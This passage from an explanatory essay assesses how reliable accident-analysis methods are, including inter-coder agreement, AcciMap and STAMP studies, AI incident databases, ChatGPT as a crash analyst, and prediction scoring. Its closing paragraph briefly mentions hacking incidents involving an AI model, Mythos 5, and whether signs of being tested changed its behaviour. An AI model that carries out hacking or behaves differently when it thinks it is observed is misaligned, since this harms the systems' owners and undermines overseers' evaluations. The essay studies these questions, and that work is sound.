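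kappa = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.175 / 0.375 ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A third coder who wrote "human error" on every report without reading it would agree with coder A 75% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

The 80% figure also doesn't show where the coders disagreed. At least one of them chose "other" for 35 reports, and they agreed on only 15 of those. A researcher looking for software failures would be searching among those 35 reports.

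### How well HFACS coders agree

HFACS should do well on such tests because its fixed list of categories leaves less to the analyst's judgment. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell's *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* reviewed 14 papers from 2001 to 2014, most of which reported acceptable agreement. Wiegmann and Shappell had created HFACS. Bruce Burnham, of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied in a letter that only three studies had tested HFACS specifically for agreement between coders, and that two of them had found it unreliable. He added that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the military version of HFACS was unreliable. According to O'Connor's *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, that version adds a further level of fine-grained categories,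 which gives coders more ways to differ.

The results also depend on what researchers ask the coders to do. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, had 125 trained safety professionals classify 95 causes from real accidents, and concluded that the method was reliable. The researchers had already extracted the causes and picked five for each of the 19 categories. With causes spread that evenly, chance agreement is only about 5%, so kappa would be almost as high as the raw percentage agreement. Causes in real reports are spread less evenly, so the same coders would probably get a lower kappa on them.

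Under conditions closer to ordinary work, *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, a study in military air traffic control, found low agreement on categories among both controllers and human factors specialists.

*Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, reports better agreement among three trained analysts, with kappas of about 0.64 for two sets of observations from heart operating rooms. But observers had recorded those events as part of a study, whereas the narrative in a crash report often comes from a company that may face a lawsuit.

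### Thirty analysts and the Tempe crash

The most careful test on an AI accident is *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023). Thirty safety practitioners in Queensland, Australia, analysed the Tempe crash twice, four weeks apart, with AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet. AcciNet is a newer method that attaches causes to a network of tasks. The practitioners had training in each method, a practice run on a ferry disaster, and an hour for each analysis.

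The researchers gave participants the causes. For AcciMap, each person received a list of 37, placed each cause at one of eight levels and drew arrows between the causes. For STAMP-CAST, each person matched 17 causes to points in a diagram of who controlled what, then classified the type of failure.

The researchers scored agreement with a correlation coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. When two coders use each label equally often, this coefficient equals kappa, so the coders in the invented example would score 0.47. They compared each of the 30 participants' work with that participant's own earlier work, and compared the work of ten experienced participants with one another's.

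| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

With STAMP-CAST, analysts seem to agree slightly more with other analysts than with their own earlier analyses. This is probably because the second column covers only experienced analysts, all of whom had by then received a second round of training.

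The AcciMap results are worse than the overall score suggests, because analysts agreed least on the arrows. An arrow means that one thing contributed to another, which is what a reader of a causal analysis wants to know, whereas a level such as "company management" only classifies a cause. Typically, one analyst put 57% of the causes at the same level as another analyst did, but drew only 27% of the other's arrows. After four weeks, analysts reproduced 36% of their own arrows.

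Most participants were new to all three methods, and experts with weeks to work might have agreed more. But the task was also much easier than a real reanalysis, because nobody had to find the causes in the NTSB's docket. The study therefore does not show whether a second reader of Macrae's 48 documents would have found his 24 patterns.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes a smaller study that gives some idea of how much analyses vary when analysts have more freedom. Three teams made AcciMaps of the same health care case and drew 15, 21 and 31 links. They identified causes close to the physical events more consistently than organisational ones.

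### Four studies of one ferry disaster

The South Korean ferry Sewol sank in April 2014, killing more than 300 passengers. Several research teams analysed the disaster separately. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared two studies that used the AcciMap method with two that used STAMP. The analysts in these four studies had chosen the causes themselves, as people who reread public records do.

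The two STAMP studies shared 65% of their causes and the two AcciMap studies shared 38%. The overlap between studies using different methods was as low as 8%. Some of that gap may come from vocabulary, because an AcciMap user may record an event where a STAMP user records a missing control. Two studies per method are also too few to separate the effect of the method from that of the teams.

Even the overlap depends on judgement, because someone has to decide whether "poor training" in one study is the same cause as "crew unprepared" in another. A conference paper from a year earlier, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), compared four studies of the same disaster and put the figures at 61% and 31%. It also found that each study's recommendations reflected what its analyst knew and cared about.

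Filho and colleagues call the overlap between methods "validity", but methods can agree and still be wrong, as the eight Tempe analyses were about the brakes. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, came closer to measuring validity by comparing practitioners' analyses with an expert analysis. They found that AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet all fell short of a satisfactory standard. An expert analysis is probably better than a beginner's, but it is also an interpretation of the record.

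### Incident databases built from news

All of these studies concern accidents that were officially investigated, but most incidents in AI incident databases were not. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, looked at three such databases and found that all relied on media coverage submitted by members of the public.

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. None covers the whole database, according to Sidhu and colleagues. In one scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, coders record what a system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault caused the incident. They mark each label as "known" or "potential".

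This is a sensible precaution, because a news story seldom contains enough information to identify a technical fault. But it helps only if later users keep the two kinds of label apart. Someone who counts every incident labelled with biased training data, regardless of the kind of label, will produce a statistic based on educated guesses. High agreement on the "potential" labels wouldn't make them safer to use, since coders with similar training are likely to make similar guesses.

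Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept in *From Incidents to Insights* that the database does not teach engineers to avoid one another's technical failures, which its founders hoped it would. They argue that it is more useful for studying who takes responsibility after an incident. They analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and looked closely at the 48 incidents in which editors had tagged a public response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer.

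Knowing who was responsible did not seem to lead to more accountability. Many incidents involving systems that a large technology company had both built and run drew little or no formal response. Deepfakes by unknown people produced the strongest demands for new laws. There was also tentative evidence that harmed organisations got more substantial responses than harmed individual users.

The argument is persuasive within the limits of its material, because a news story can be first-hand evidence of what a company said in public even though it is second-hand evidence of why a model failed. The patterns are less reliable, because editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and 48 is a small number to divide by type of victim and developer. A company may also have apologised privately, or in a statement that nobody submitted. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that sampling bias heavily affects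 the database's statistics.

### Language models as analysts

Language models could make these analyses much cheaper, and a researcher could run the same model on one report a hundred times to measure its consistency. Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025), in *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, tried ChatGPT 3.5 on British Airways flight 5390, which lost a cockpit windscreen in 1990 because maintenance staff had installed the windscreen with the wrong bolts.

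The researchers took the model through nine steps of a CAST analysis. They accepted its answer unchanged in one step, supplemented it in seven, and drew the control structure diagram themselves. At first the model's output covered only the maintenance technicians and their procedures. It added the airline's quality control and the aviation authority after the researchers prompted it to. It left out air traffic control, then in a later attempt placed it under the crew's command. It also gave a part number that did not match the official report, which matters because the accident involved the wrong parts. Its AcciMap diagrams were too superficial to use.

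ChatGPT 3.5 was already old when the paper appeared, and current models would very probably do better, but the design of the test is a more lasting problem. The researchers knew the official findings and kept correcting the model until its answers resembled their own, so the final agreement is weak evidence of what it would have found alone. Accounts of the accident are also widely available online, so the model may have recalled the causes instead of working them out. A current model analysing the Tempe crash might do the same, since its training data probably includes the NTSB's final report and Macrae's paper.

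A fairer test would use an investigation that ended after the model was trained. Researchers would give the model only the factual reports, then compare the causes it identified with those identified by several people who had read the same files. They would also need more than one model, because repeated runs of the same model may all make the same mistake.

### Errors that every reader shares

If one person overlooks a page or misjudges a causal link, additional analysts, human or artificial, will probably notice. But they will all lack any information that the record leaves out. Ten more readers of Cruise's documents would have had to assume, as Koopman did, that the redactions hid nothing contradictory. Their agreement would show that he had read the documents carefully, but not what the redactions hid.

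Hindsight is another shared source of error. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a historical event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than those who were not, and asking them to ignore it made little difference.

Everyone who rereads the Tempe record knows that Herzberg died. Uber's one-second delay therefore looks reckless, and perhaps it was, but knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge how the delay looked to the engineers, who were trying to stop false alarms. This hindsight bias may push all the readers in the same direction and so make them agree more. Researchers could measure the effect by giving one group the design documents without mentioning the crash, giving another the whole file, and comparing how dangerous each group thinks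 the delay was.

### Predictions made before the logs come out

Companies and courts sometimes release evidence after analysts have published their explanations, which makes it possible to test whether those explanations were valid. The release of the Tesla narratives allowed such a test by accident, because journalists had already described many of the crashes from the redacted reports. In a deliberate test, analysts would write down specific claims, give each a probability, and give them to a third party before the release.

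The Brier score is a standard way to grade such predictions. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, so lower scores are better. For example, the claim that Tesla's software drove into something was true of five of the 17 robotaxi crashes.

| Probability given for every crash | Brier score |
|---|---|
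| 90% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.21 |

A sceptic who answered 90% every time would have scored much worse than someone who answered 50% every time. To score much below 0.21, an analyst would have had to tell the crashes apart using the speeds and other visible fields. Secondary reanalysis is supposed to involve that skill, and the score would measure whether the analyst had it.

Analysts could do this now for investigations that are still open. They could predict whether the log from the Katy crash will show that the car warned its driver, or whether the Waymo in Austin had registered uncertainty about the school bus's lights before the first car passed it. The predictions have to be narrow enough to check against a log, which rules out claims like "Uber had a poor safety culture."

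Such tests would cover only the evidence that someone eventually releases, and logs alone can seldom settle a counterfactual claim.

Developers of AI models could also test counterfactual claims. They could publish a transcript, ask outsiders to predict how the model would behave after a stated change, and only then publish the results of rerunning the model with that change. Anthropic's first explanation of the hacking incidents would have done badly in such a test, because adding signs that the systems were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did.
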